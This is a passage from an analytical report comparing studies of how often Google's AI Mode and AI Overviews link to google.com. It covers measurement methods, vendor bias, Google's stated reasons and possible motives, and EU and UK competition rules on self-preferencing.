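Yet google.com's share varied only between 5.5% and 5.7% between runs, and other large sites were similarly steady. Reddit stayed between 1.3% and 1.5%, and Indeed between 1.7% and 1.8%. Google's share later rose by 11.7 percentage points, more than fifty times its variation between runs.

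Chance in the selection of keywords would not explain the rise either. If SE Ranking had drawn another 10,000 keywords at random from the same pool, the number of answers with Business Profile links would probably have been within about 60 of June's 902. A difference of 60 would have moved Google's share by less than half a percentage point. Neither this estimate nor the volatility test covers a random draw from a different pool, such as one with more travel keywords and fewer finance keywords.

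The strongest evidence for the tripling is the appearance of search-page links, which rose from none in June to 59% of google.com links in February. Reweighting the June niches could not have produced these links, because none of the niches had any. A change in keywords could explain the rise only if the June list had missed almost every question that triggers such links. That is hard to believe, because its 10,000 keywords were broad enough to make Indeed, Wikipedia and NerdWallet leading sources.

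The keyword lists could more easily explain the rest of the rise, from 5.7% to the roughly 8% that remains without search-page links. They could also explain part of the rise above 8%, because AI Mode may have started linking some hotel names to a search instead of a Business Profile. In that case, the February list contained more questions about places than its Business Profile links suggest. How SE Ranking sorted the links matters less, because mistaking some profile links for search pages would change the breakdown but not the total of 17.42%.

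AI Mode began linking to Google's search pages in large numbers, which raised Google's share substantially. A comparison using the same keywords might have shown the share doubling or quadrupling instead of tripling.

### One day in June and one in February

Each sample shows a single day. The June sample was taken a month after AI Mode's public launch, and the February sample was taken while Google was changing its links. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs* reported another redesign, announced within days of SE Ranking's count. Such changes can also reach users gradually. When Google announced the December changes, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) noted that people had already seen some new link designs.

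The date could therefore bias the February figure of 17.42% in either direction. The figure is too high for early 2026 as a whole if Google was running a short test with many search-page links, but too low for the weeks that followed if Google was still rolling these links out to more users.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the share of answers with citations in the separate Gemini app fell from 99% to 76% within a few weeks in early 2026, when the layout of the answers also changed. A company that measured the app only before the change would have reported a different rate from one that measured it only after.

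SISTRIX provides some evidence that mid-February was not unusual for AI Mode. It tracked the same 82,619 prompts every week from 17 December 2025 to 8 April 2026, across six countries and three AI services. In AI Mode, an average of 56% of the domains cited each week had not appeared in the answer to the same prompt a week earlier. This rate did not steadily rise or fall over the 17 weeks. However, SISTRIX does not report google.com's weekly share, so it may have missed a temporary peak in links to Google.

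The growth in outside links also may not hold for AI Mode after February. *Google Slashes Number of Unique URLs Cited in AI Mode, Gemini* (Robinson, 2026), a study for the marketing company Evertune, repeated the same 330 prompts throughout April and May 2026. The number of different pages that AI Mode cited fell by 59% from late April to the end of May.

Robinson attributes the fall to less variety, not just to fewer citations. The figures for AI Mode suggest both. Citations per page rose by only 8%, so if the two percentages cover the same weeks, total citations fell by more than half. The periods may not match exactly, because one percentage compares the two months and the other covers late April to late May. Even so, links to other sites may well have become fewer that spring.

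The lost links did not go to Google.com. Of the more than 20,000 domains that AI Mode cited in both months, only YouTube's share rose by a percentage point or more. In this case, the number of links to other sites could fall sharply while their share barely changed. The reverse happened between SE Ranking's two samples.

### Location and login

The June figures come from American searches without a login. Deda states neither the country nor the type of account for February.

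Location can affect AI Mode's answers even when a question does not mention a place. Khromova noticed that AI Mode often adapted its answers to where the user seemed to be, and gave examples from North Carolina, Denver and Texas. If the February searches came from a large city with many listed businesses, they could have produced more Business Profile links and a higher Google share. Searches from areas with fewer listings would have had the opposite effect.

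If the February sample included other countries, outside links in American answers probably grew by more than a third. SISTRIX found 16.1 domains per answer in the United States but only 11.8 in Spain and 12.3 in France, so including countries like these would have lowered the February average.

The type of account matters less, since it made little difference in June. But by February, some subscribers could use a model that ran more searches. If SE Ranking used such accounts, the answers it collected may have contained more outside links than most people saw, which would also have lowered Google's share.

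### Keywords are not conversations

Both samples consist of keywords, but people ask AI Mode longer questions and can ask follow-ups. Google's *Just ask anything* describes how they can move from an AI Overview into a conversation with AI Mode.

A short keyword such as "hotels Chicago" calls for a list of places, and such lists bring links to Google. Someone who has chosen a hotel might then ask whether its pool is suitable for small children, and the answer could rely on reviews from other sites. In that case, SE Ranking's figures would overstate Google's share of the links that people see. They could also understate it, because a long conversation about a trip may name more hotels and restaurants than the answer to a single keyword. The direction of this bias is unknown without a sample of real conversations. The bias affects both of SE Ranking's samples, so it matters more for the level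 of Google's share than for the rise.

### Long answers count more

Pooling all the citations gives more weight to answers with many links. For example, one answer might have 30 links, 15 of them to Google, while two others have ten links each and none to Google. The pooled share would be 30% (15 of 50), but the average of the three answers' shares would be 17%.

Pooling overstates Google's share in the average answer if the longest answers are lists of places or names that link to Google. It understates the share if they resemble the answer on recent events that Khromova describes, which linked mostly to news sites. The effect on the tripling depends on whether this pattern changed between the samples. In June, only about one answer in ten had any google.com links. Deda does not report whether the links were as concentrated in February. If AI Mode now spreads these links over most answers,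 a typical user's experience changed more than the two percentages suggest.

### What SE Ranking has to gain

SE Ranking sells the AI Mode Tracker, a remedy for the problem it reports. The product page lists subscriptions from $103.20 a month, plus an AI search package from $71.20. Search Engine Journal disclosed this interest in its news story about the report.

The most likely bias is towards alarming results and descriptions. A study that found no change in Google's share would have been a weaker advertisement, and SE Ranking might not have published it. Deda's title asks whether Google is "stealing your clicks", and the text emphasises Google's gain in share without mentioning that other sites also received more links per keyword. On its product page, SE Ranking also promises "highly dependable" data on a site's position in AI Mode, although most of the links changed from one run to the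 next in its own test.

There is no sign that this interest distorted the counts. SE Ranking was already advertising the tracker when it published the much lower figure of 5.7% in August 2025. It also published the totals that show the growth in outside links, which it could easily have left out if it had wanted to hide that growth.

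## Do other measurements agree?

Other companies also find that google.com is one of the websites AI Mode links to most, and that its share has grown. Published figures for that share in 2026 range from 2.85% to 23.4%, because the companies ask AI Mode different questions, count links differently and divide by different totals.

### A much lower figure for the same weeks

Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, collected data around the time of SE Ranking's February sample. Its report, *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs*, covers American prompts from January and February 2026. Google.com ranks fifth among the domains AI Mode cites, with 16,878 citations, or 2.85% of the total. SE Ranking's figure for google.com, 17.42%, is about six times as high. Including YouTube raises Similarweb's figure to 7.8%, compared with SE Ranking's "around 20%".

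Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions used. Similarweb's most cited domain was Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias about games, films and television series, and no site for hotels, restaurants or travel was in Similarweb's top 20. A sample with few questions about places would produce few links to Business Profiles. But SE Ranking's results by niche don't fit this explanation as well, because google.com had 48.74% of the citations in Entertainment and Hobbies, where Fandom ought to do well.

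How each company counts citations may matter more. Similarweb records a citation "each time AI Mode references a domain in a response". If that means once per answer, a list of eight restaurants with eight Business Profile links would add one citation to Google's total in Similarweb's count and eight in SE Ranking's.

In SE Ranking's June 2025 data, google.com appeared in between 902 and 1,049 answers, and the average answer linked to an estimated eight or nine domains. Counting each domain once per answer would reduce google.com's share of citations from 5.7% to between 1.0% and 1.3%. If Google's links clustered as strongly within answers in February 2026, the same rule would reduce Google's share that month from 17.42% to between 3% and 4%, close to Similarweb's result.

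### How Ahrefs counts

Ahrefs, another seller of SEO software, also ranked google.com lower than SE Ranking did. Storyboard18's *AI Mode's top 100 sources revealed* (September 2025) reported on an Ahrefs analysis of 5.5 million AI Mode queries. Google.com came fifth, behind Wikipedia, YouTube, Google's official blog and Reddit.

BloggersPassion's *Top 100 Most Cited Domains in AI Mode* (2026) gives counts for the same five domains in the same order. Dividing them by 5.5 million produces a rate per query to set beside SE Ranking's links per answer:

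| Domain | SE Ranking, links per 100 answers | Ahrefs, mentions per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (English) | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| YouTube | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| Reddit | 18.5 | 10.7 |
| google.com | 71.6 | 10.3 |

The rates are almost identical for Wikipedia and YouTube, but for google.com they differ by a factor of seven. Ahrefs' figure of 10.3 for google.com falls within the 9.2% to 10.8% of answers that had at least one google.com link in SE Ranking's June sample. Ahrefs therefore seems to count answers rather than links. The Reddit rates are consistent with this too if an answer that links to one Reddit thread often links to a second.

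Another Ahrefs page, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026), supports this reading. It defines the monthly change in a domain's citations as the change in the number of answers that cite it. Because google.com's links were concentrated in few answers, it could rank first at SE Ranking and fifth at Ahrefs without either company having made a mistake.

### From fourth place to first

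Ahrefs overwrites its AI Mode ranking every month. SEO-Day's *Top 50 citation sources in Google AI Mode 2026* (2026), an AI-assisted article from a German SEO site, preserves the figures for July 2026. YouTube led with 21.1%, ahead of Reddit (18.5%), Facebook (10.7%) and google.com (7.1%). The ranking covers more than three million American queries.

Ahrefs divides each domain's citations by the total for the 50 most cited domains, not by all citations, which makes every share larger. Similarweb's list gives an idea of the effect. Its top 20 domains received 41.9% of all citations, so google.com's 2.85% of all citations equals 6.8% of the top 20's. Ahrefs' 7.1% and Similarweb's 2.85% are therefore closer than they appear.

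Google.com then rose from third place in October to first in November, according to Ong (2026), *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Mode (November 2026)*. Its citations grew by 53% in that month, and it received 23.4% of the citations in the top 50. Calculating back from the monthly changes for all the listed domains gives it a share of about 16% in October.

The number of different google.com pages that AI Mode cited also rose, from 652,536 in July to 1,537,289 in November. The growth therefore can't have come only from repeated links to a few pages.

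Ong gives no cause for the jump. Google was moving in-text links higher up in October and merging its AI features with ordinary Search, so a redesign is a plausible explanation. A change in how Ahrefs selected queries could also have contributed. The jump did not put google.com first in AI Overviews, where Ong reports YouTube in the lead with 24.5%.

Individual citations change even faster than these rankings. In *How Stable Are AI Citations?*, Makosiewicz and Guan (2026) tracked about 37,500 citations in five AI tools every day for 20 days. Between 50% and 83% were gone a day later, and about three-quarters of those came back before the study ended. Makosiewicz and Guan advise against judging a site's visibility from a single check. This advice applies less to SE Ranking's totals, which barely changed between runs.

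### Profound's 8.4-fold rise

Profound reports the fastest growth. In its data, google.com's share of AI Mode citations rose 8.4-fold between 15 April and 30 June 2026, making it the second most cited domain. Profound attributes the increase almost entirely to Business Profiles and Product Knowledge Panels. The profiles appeared most in travel, home services, restaurants, real estate and healthcare. The panels appeared mainly when people compared products or asked about compatibility or specifications.

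Profound gives the multiple but not the starting or ending share. Its figure of more than 32 million links counts only links to Business Profiles. Goodwin's *Google is AI Mode’s No. 2 most-cited domain* repeats that figure in a note about the data, where readers could easily mistake it for the size of the whole sample.

An 8.4-fold increase in google.com's share of citations conflicts with SE Ranking's figure. The share must have started below 11.9%, or it would have ended above 100%. Because google.com ranked second, it could have ended with at most half of all citations, so it must have started below 6%. SE Ranking had measured 17.42% two months earlier.

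Either google.com's share fell by about two-thirds between 12 February and 15 April, or the two companies measured different things. There is little evidence of a fall. In March, Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported a Google test that replaced some direct links to websites with cards that open over the answer. A wider launch of these cards could explain the growth in Google's share after April, but not an earlier drop.

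Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Showing More Links & Citations Within AI Mode?* (2026) described answers with unusually many citations on 30 April. More links to other sites would have lowered Google's share, but Profound's measurement period had begun two weeks earlier. The writer also couldn't tell whether Google was running a test or those queries just produced many links.

A difference in method is more likely. Similarweb put google.com below 6% in January and February, so a low starting point in April would not be surprising from a company that counts differently from SE Ranking.

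Google's measured share could also depend heavily on where a tool looks for links. In SE Ranking's June 2025 sample, 6,833 of the 6,971 google.com links were inside the text. A tool that recorded only links outside the text would have found the other 138, about 0.1% of the links it collected. Google's share in that tool's data could later multiply just because Google moved its cards or the tool started reading the text. Profound does not describe its method in enough detail to show whether this happened.

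SE Ranking seems to record links that others leave out, since it reports more links per answer. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Semrush found an average of 11.4 sources per AI Mode answer in American data from January to April 2026. SE Ranking collected 19.3 citations per keyword in February. Semrush may count a page once when AI Mode links to it twice, and it uses different prompts, so the gap does not show which links are missing.

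PPC Land also reports brand "mentions" from the Semrush study, which counts a mention when an answer names a brand, even without a link. Google's 18.3 million mentions in Gemini therefore don't measure how often Gemini links to Google.

Even if Google.com started from a low share, Profound's result is hard to reconcile with Robinson's study for Evertune, in which only YouTube gained a percentage point or more of AI Mode's citations between April and May. Google.com could still have multiplied its share if it started from a fraction of a percent, or if most of the growth came in June. An 8.4-fold rise could mean growth from 0.5% to 4.2% or from 5% to 42%, which would affect other websites very differently.

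### Product cards or search pages?

SE Ranking and Profound also disagree about which Google pages AI Mode links to. SE Ranking found mostly links to ordinary search results in February, while Profound attributes the later growth to profiles and product cards. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is AI Mode’s No. 2 Cited Domain, Data Shows* concludes that most of the growth was in the cards, not in links to Google's organic results.

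The labels may explain some of this, because SE Ranking may have counted some product cards as search results. Both have google.com/search addresses. Product cards probably don't make up most of the 59%, though. If they did, one would expect Google's lead to be especially large in a shopping niche. Deda says it was especially large in Travel, Entertainment and Real Estate, none of which consists mainly of questions about products.

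Profound could have made the opposite mistake by classing every google.com/search address as a Product Knowledge Panel. Its figure for product cards would then include ordinary search pages, and the two companies could be describing the same links under different names. Opening a few hundred of the addresses in each sample would show whether they are.

Neither mistake would explain the conflict over Google's total share, since both kinds of page are on google.com.

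### What 43% of AI Overviews means in citations

SE Ranking's data on AI Overviews offer a better comparison with its AI Mode figures, because the same company collected both. On 15 April 2025 it searched for 100,013 keywords in Denver, Houston, Los Angeles, New York and Washington, DC. Postol (2025), in *AI Overviews Research: How Google's AI answers vary across five states in the US*, reports that 61,437 of the 141,507 resulting AI Overviews (43.42%) contained links to Google's ordinary search results. The rate barely varied by location, from 43.11% in Washington to 43.75% in Houston.

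The 43% is a response share, so it can't be set against AI Mode's 17% of citations, as Search Engine Journal did in March. The study does, however, contain the counts needed to convert it. New York and Houston had the lowest and highest totals:

| April 2025 | New York | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 27,753 | 28,664 |
| All source links | 368,209 | 382,812 |
| Links to google.com | 79,139 | 82,685 |
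| Google's share if the source links include them | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Google's share if the source links exclude them | 17.7% | 17.8% |

The study doesn't make clear whether its total for source links includes the in-text links to Google's search pages, so Google's citation share in AI Overviews was somewhere between 17.7% and 21.6%. AI Mode's share of 17.42% in February 2026 was just below that range. Comparing it with 43% would wrongly suggest that AI Mode's share was less than half that of AI Overviews.

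The conversion also makes SE Ranking's account of the rise in AI Mode's google.com share more credible. By February 2026, AI Mode had gained the search-page links that AI Overviews already had in spring 2025, and its google.com share had reached a similar level. Google seems to have brought this feature from AI Overviews to AI Mode.

Across all AI Overviews, the average was about 2.9 google.com links per answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google Links To Itself* reported in May 2025 that each answer typically includes four to six links to Google, but that figure applies only to the AI Overviews that link to Google's results.

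Ahrefs' later figures for AI Overviews are again much lower. SEO-Day's *Top 50 cited websites in AI Overviews* gives google.com 6.0% of the leading sites' citations in June 2026. SE Ranking found google.com in about 44% of AI Overviews, and YouTube, Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia in about 13% each. Google would therefore have come first whether SE Ranking counted answers or links, so the counting method can't explain the difference. Google may have removed many of these links in the 14 months between the two measurements, or Ahrefs may not record all of them.

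### Academic audits

Unlike the company studies, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI answers directly with ordinary Search. On 7 and 8 December 2025, the researchers collected Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and answers from the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for 11,500 queries. All three gave sources for 7,439 of them. Google.com and YouTube each appeared for significantly more queries in AI Overviews than in the ordinary results, while most of the other large websites whose presence changed a lot appeared for fewer.

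Google's ordinary results rarely link to other pages of Google results, so almost any such link in an AI Overview counts as an increase for google.com. The YouTube finding is stronger evidence of a preference for Google's own sites, because YouTube videos regularly appear in ordinary results too.

Grossman and colleagues studied AI Overviews rather than AI Mode, and measured the share of queries rather than citations, but their work suggests another reason trackers may disagree. They compared lists of sources by dividing the number of shared pages by the number of distinct pages across both lists. Two simultaneous runs on the same type of device scored 0.66 on average. The score fell to 0.64 when the city changed and to 0.55 when one run used a phone and the other a desktop. If AI Mode behaves similarly, trackers that simulate phones could get noticeably different links from those that simulate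 desktops.

A larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), collected AI Overviews and their citations for 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. It doesn't cover AI Mode either, but its code and data are public, so other researchers can check its citation counts, which they can't do with most of the companies' figures.

### The figures side by side

| Source | Date | Product and sample | Unit | Result for google.com |
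|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postol, SE Ranking | April 2025 | AI Overviews, 100,013 keywords in five places | Share of answers with links to Google results | 43.42% |
| Same data, converted | April 2025 | As above | Share of all citations | 17.7% to 21.6% |
| Khromova, SE Ranking | June 2025 | AI Mode, 10,000 keywords | Share of all citations | 5.7%, first |
| Storyboard18, from Ahrefs | September 2025 | AI Mode, 5.5 million queries | Rank by mentions | Fifth |
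| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | AI Overviews, 11,500 queries | Share of queries | Higher than in ordinary Search |
| Similarweb | January–February 2026 | AI Mode, about 591,000 citations | Share of all citations | 2.85%, fifth |
| Deda, SE Ranking | February 2026 | AI Mode, 68,313 keywords | Share of all citations | 17.42%, first |
| Profound | April–June 2026 | AI Mode, total not stated | Growth in citation share | 8.4-fold, second |
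| SEO-Day, from Ahrefs | June 2026 | AI Overviews, over 3 million queries | Share of leading sites' citations | 6.0% |
| SEO-Day, from Ahrefs | July 2026 | AI Mode, over 3 million queries | Share of top-50 citations | 7.1%, fourth |
| Ong, Ahrefs | November 2026 | AI Mode, number of queries not stated | Share of top-50 citations | 23.4%, first |

All four companies that ranked domains in AI Mode put google.com in the top five every time. SE Ranking, Profound and Ahrefs each published results for more than one date, and all three found a large increase, although over different periods. The companies that break down Google's links also agree that Business Profiles are an important part of them. No other company has reproduced SE Ranking's 17.42% figure or its finding that most of the links open ordinary search results.

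## Why does Google link to its own pages, and do competition rules allow it?

In April 2025, Google said that AI Overviews link to new Google searches to save people from typing a follow-up query. This was before such links appeared in SE Ranking's data for AI Mode. Critics suspect that Google mainly wants to show more ads. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

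The European Union and the United Kingdom have rules against Google favouring its own services, and the UK rules explicitly cover AI answers. Neither has decided whether AI Mode's links to google.com break its rules. Under EU law, links to Business Profiles, flights and product cards are easier to challenge than links to ordinary search results.

### How the links began

In March 2025, Sachin Patel noticed that some underlined words in AI Overviews opened a new Google search. Schwartz reported this as a test in *Google AI Overviews caught linking back to its own search results*. Small link icons in the same answers opened a side panel with links to publishers and other outside websites, but the underlined words looked more like ordinary hyperlinks.

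On 11 April, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had made the links an official feature of AI Overviews in English in the United States, on both phones and computers. Google had also added such links to two other parts of its results page, "Things to do" and "People also ask". SE Ranking found links to Google's results in 43% of the AI Overviews it collected four days later. Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, posted an example with 31 of these links in one answer.

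AI Mode gained the links later, some time between SE Ranking's samples of June 2025 and February 2026.

### Google's explanation

Google told Search Engine Roundtable that people who read an AI Overview often then search for one of its terms by hand. It said that people have a much better experience when they don't have to rewrite a query, and that its tests showed they found links on those terms helpful. It gave no figures from the tests.

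Google's comparison with "People also search for" is only partly convincing. Users can see from that list's heading that its links lead to another search, whereas a linked word in the middle of a sentence looks like a reference to a source.

Google said that AI Overviews still had prominent links to the web, and that it was adding more. Its systems prioritize outside websites when they rate those sites as highly likely to help the user. This suggests that a search link is partly a fallback for when Google isn't sure which page to recommend.

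The fallback idea doesn't fit SE Ranking's results by niche very well. Google.com had its highest published share in Travel, a subject with many useful websites. If AI Mode names a hotel, the hotel's own site is an obvious page to link to. The idea that links save typing fits better, because answers about travel and entertainment contain many names that a reader might want to look up.

### What Google says about links in AI Mode

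Google's statement of April 2025 doesn't mention AI Mode, and its paper on AI Mode from the test phase doesn't discuss links that open another Google search. In the paper, Google describes links as a way to find web pages that people might not have discovered otherwise, and promises a "wider and more diverse set of helpful web content" than AI Overviews could offer.

The same is true of the changes that Budaraju announced in May 2026. Besides the extra links and previews, Google began to label links to a user's news subscriptions and to show short extracts from forums and social media, with the name of the author or community. The examples are all outside material, such as a guide to cycling on the Pacific coast and an article about a restored stream in Seoul.

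Links to search pages in AI Mode look like the same feature as in AI Overviews, so Google's reasons may well be the same. Links to Business Profiles need a different explanation, because a profile isn't a follow-up search. Most likely, Google includes them because someone who asks about a restaurant wants its address and opening hours, which Google already has in a standard format. This would also explain why AI Mode linked to Business Profiles before it linked to search pages.

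### The advertising argument

Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, offered a less flattering explanation alongside Google's statement, as a personal opinion that might be wrong. Schwartz suggested that Google had not found a good way to make money from AI Overviews, so it sent users to further results pages, which were less likely to contain an AI Overview and more likely to have many ads. Google earns money when people click on those ads.

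Schwartz also suggested that Google needs to show that people are searching more. Each click on a search-page link starts a new search, so the links could raise the number of searches even if people had no more questions than before.

The first part of this argument has weakened since April 2025. AI Mode now shows ads, and SE Ranking's later study found them on nearly one in three commercial queries. Google no longer has to send users away from an AI answer to show them an ad, although an ordinary results page may still earn more.

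The results by niche also give the argument little support. If Google placed links mainly to sell ads, it would probably place many in Insurance and Finance, because advertisers typically pay some of their highest prices per click for searches about insurance and loans. But google.com's share of citations was very low in those niches. It was far higher in Entertainment and Hobbies, where many questions are about films or games and have little to do with buying anything. This is weak evidence, because the shares include Business Profiles as well as search pages, and because Travel, which had the highest share, is also lucrative for advertising.

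Microsoft's search engine, Bing, began adding similar links at about the same time as Google. The two companies may have independently found the links useful to readers, but Microsoft also sells search ads, so ad revenue could explain its decision too.

### What evidence would separate the two explanations?

An increase in searches would not show which explanation is right, because either could cause one. Google's paper reports that people who use AI Overviews "use Search more and are more satisfied with their results", but gives no data. They may search more because the answers prompt new questions, or because they haven't yet found what they need.

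In 2024, Google tested changes to European hotel results that it opposed. It complained that people took longer to find hotels, partly because they had to search more. Search Engine Roundtable (2026), which reports the complaint, notes the irony that AI Overviews and AI Mode also lead users to search more. Extra searches could be a bad sign in the hotel test and not in AI search if people search more for different reasons in each case. Google would have to show that they do.

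The best test would randomly show some users answers with search-page links and others the same answers without them. If the links mainly save typing, users who get them should type fewer follow-up searches and finish sooner. If the links mainly bring in advertising, those users should see and click on more ads without finding what they want any faster. The results could also show both effects.

Only Google can run this test on its own users. It says it has tested the links, and its 2024 hotel test shows that it can measure the relevant effects. That test covered satisfaction, the time people needed, how many gave up, and how much traffic reached hotels and booking sites. Google published those findings when they supported its case against regulation. For the links in AI answers, it has offered only a general statement that people find them helpful.

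Outside researchers could still check part of the advertising argument. They could open the search-page links in a large sample of AI Mode answers and count the ads on the pages or panels that appear. If there were hardly any ads, the argument would be much weaker for AI Mode. Many ads would show that Google benefits from the links, though not that it added them for this reason. Internal documents about the decision to launch the links would be better evidence of Google's motive.

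### What EU law forbids

Under the law on self-preferencing, how Google treats its competitors matters more than Google's motives. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining self-preferencing*, defines the term as a platform treating its own products better than competing products on the same platform. The standard example is Google Shopping, the company's price comparison service.

In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion over its comparison shopping service. Google displayed its own comparison results with pictures at or near the top of the page. Its algorithms could push rival comparison sites far down the list, but did not demote Google's own service in the same way. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. It also said that whether a dominant company breaks the law by favouring its own products depends on the circumstances.

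That case rested on Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, the general ban on abusing a dominant position. Since March 2024, Google has also had to follow the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places stricter duties on very large platforms known as gatekeepers. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies.

The Commission applied this rule to Google Search in July 2026. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the three conditions that the Commission used to identify a breach:

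1. Google offers a service that is separate from its search engine and appears in or beside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there.
3. Google gives its own service better treatment.

"Ranking" here includes how often Google displays a service, how much information it shows, whether it adds pictures and what users can do without leaving the page. The other company's service only has to do a similar job and needn't be a perfect substitute.

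The Commission does not have to prove that anyone lost money or visitors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected that there was no evidence of harm to rival services or users, but the Commission replied that the DMA applies regardless of a practice's effects on competition. So proof that people like Google's links would not by itself make them lawful.

### Are Google's search results a separate service?

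The first condition is the main obstacle to a case against search-page links. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns information related to their query. A page of ordinary Google results fits that definition. If AI Mode is part of Google Search, a link to such a page only takes the user from one part of the search engine to another.

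A complainant could argue that AI Mode is a separate product that favours Google's search engine over Bing or DuckDuckGo, but Article 6(5) might then not apply to AI Mode's links. The DMA's duties apply to the services that the Commission has formally listed. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) names eight for Alphabet, including Google Search, Google Maps and YouTube, but does not list AI Mode under its own name. The complainant would also have to show that AI Mode ranks rival search engines, as the second condition requires.

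Courts haven't settled how AI answers fit these definitions. PPC Land mentions a Frankfurt ruling in a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview. The judges interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether AI summaries fall within the definition of a search engine.

A more fundamental version of the complaint is that the AI answer is itself the service Google favours. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) cites reports from May that the Commission was concerned about whether Google engages in self-preferencing when it uses its own language model to write the most prominent item on the page. If so, the problem would exist even if every link in the answer led to an outside website.

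A link to a search page could also matter indirectly. Someone who clicks on a hotel's name in AI Mode may reach a results page where Google displays its own hotel listings above those of booking sites. The link would bring more people to that page, but any unfair treatment would come from the page's layout, which the Commission's decision already covers.

### Why other Google pages are easier to challenge

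The Commission found that Google favoured nine services. Several of them resemble pages that AI Mode links to:

| Destination of the link | Share of AI Mode's google.com links, February 2026 | Related services in the Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 59% | None |
| Business Profiles | 36.1% | Local places, hotels, Google Maps |
| Google Flights | 0.1% | Flights |
| Product Knowledge Panels | Not stated | Products |

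Google Flights is the clearest example. Users can compare airlines' offers and start a booking, and other companies run similar services. The Commission regards a commercial feature as separate from the search engine when people can filter and compare competing offers with a view to a transaction. But AI Mode rarely links to Google Flights, so the strongest legal argument applies to very few links.

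Product Knowledge Panels, the cards to which Profound attributes much of the later growth, may be almost as easy to challenge. They show prices and sellers, much like a price comparison site. The Commission's decision covers both Google's paid product ads and its free product listings. Under the decision's second test for a separate service, a feature falls outside the definition of a search engine if Google fills it with information from a limited group of suppliers instead of searching the whole web. Panels that rely on data from selected shops or comparison services could meet this test too.

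Business Profiles are the most important case, because the legal argument is plausible and there are many links to them. The Commission criticised the buttons for directions and restaurant reservations on Google's pages about individual places. These buttons open Google Maps, while rival services have no comparable link to their own maps. The window that AI Mode opened for a business in SE Ranking's June 2025 tests looked much like one of these pages. Sites like Tripadvisor also publish pages about the same hotels and restaurants, so there are similar services to compare with Google's.

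Google can reasonably defend linking to a single business profile, which gives facts such as an address and opening hours but doesn't let the user compare businesses. In the DMA case, the Commission agreed with Alphabet that search results can take any form, including a direct answer, but insisted that what matters is what a feature does. By that test, a single profile is close to a direct answer, while a list of eight restaurants, each with a rating and a link to its profile, is closer to a comparison service.

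YouTube is not one of the nine services in the decision. It is distinct from Google Search, and rival video sites exist, so a complaint about AI Mode's YouTube links could meet the first two conditions. The complainant would still have to show that AI Mode favours YouTube videos over similar ones on other sites. A large share of citations wouldn't prove this, because YouTube has far more videos than most of its rivals.

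### The Commission's decision on Google Search

The Commission opened its DMA investigation in March 2024 and announced a fine of €890 million on 23 July 2026. Of that, €460 million was for self-preferencing in Search and the rest concerned the Google Play app store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google had 60 days to comply or risk further payments of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

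The decision doesn't deal with AI Overviews or AI Mode. In its press release, the Commission says only that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both features, and that talks will continue. It gives no deadline and doesn't describe the proposals, so it is unknown whether they include any change to the links in AI answers.

Google changed its ordinary results in Europe on 8 September. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a layout with one specialised search service at the top and two more shown below it in less detail. A row of hotels, airlines or restaurants follows, without features such as live prices. Google called the change the largest reduction in quality in its history, but Stanciuc notes that all the figures behind this claim come from Google.

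The new layout could change what users see when they follow AI Mode's links to Google search pages, even if the answers stay the same. A link that opens a search for hotels might now lead a European user to a page where Booking.com or Expedia is more prominent. SE Ranking collected its samples long before the change, so its figures can't show whether this happens.

### The publishers' complaints

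On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a separate investigation under the EU's general competition rules into the material Google uses to write its AI answers. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the main concern about websites is that Google may have used publishers' work for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying fairly or letting them refuse. The investigation also covers videos that people upload to YouTube.

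The European Publishers Council (2026) also filed a formal complaint on 10 February 2026, arguing that Google's AI answers replace the articles they draw on and that publishers can't opt out without becoming less visible in Search. It wants the Commission to give publishers control over the use of their work, a system of payment, and information about how AI features affect their traffic.

In its announcement, the European Publishers Council accuses Google of building a search engine that "retains users within Google's own ecosystem". Links that open another Google search could do that, but the summary of the complaint doesn't make this argument. It describes AI Mode as "links-light or links-free", which doesn't match the long lists of links that SE Ranking found. A more accurate criticism would be that AI Mode has plenty of links, but a growing share of them lead to Google.

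In the summer of 2026, the Commission asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out from AI features was useful, with replies due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). An opt-out would let a publisher keep its articles out of AI answers, but it wouldn't change where the remaining links lead. If many publishers used it, Google's share of the links could rise, because AI Mode would have fewer outside pages to cite.

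Five French associations joined the case on 29 October. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they represent magazines, specialist publications, online news sites and digital marketing businesses, among others. They want to give the Commission evidence collected since Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July. In their public statement, they criticise the lack of control over the use of articles and the likely loss of visits, but they do not include the evidence.

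### The British requirements

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the Commission on AI answers. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows it to set rules specifically for Google. The CMA has since introduced two such rules that affect AI Mode.

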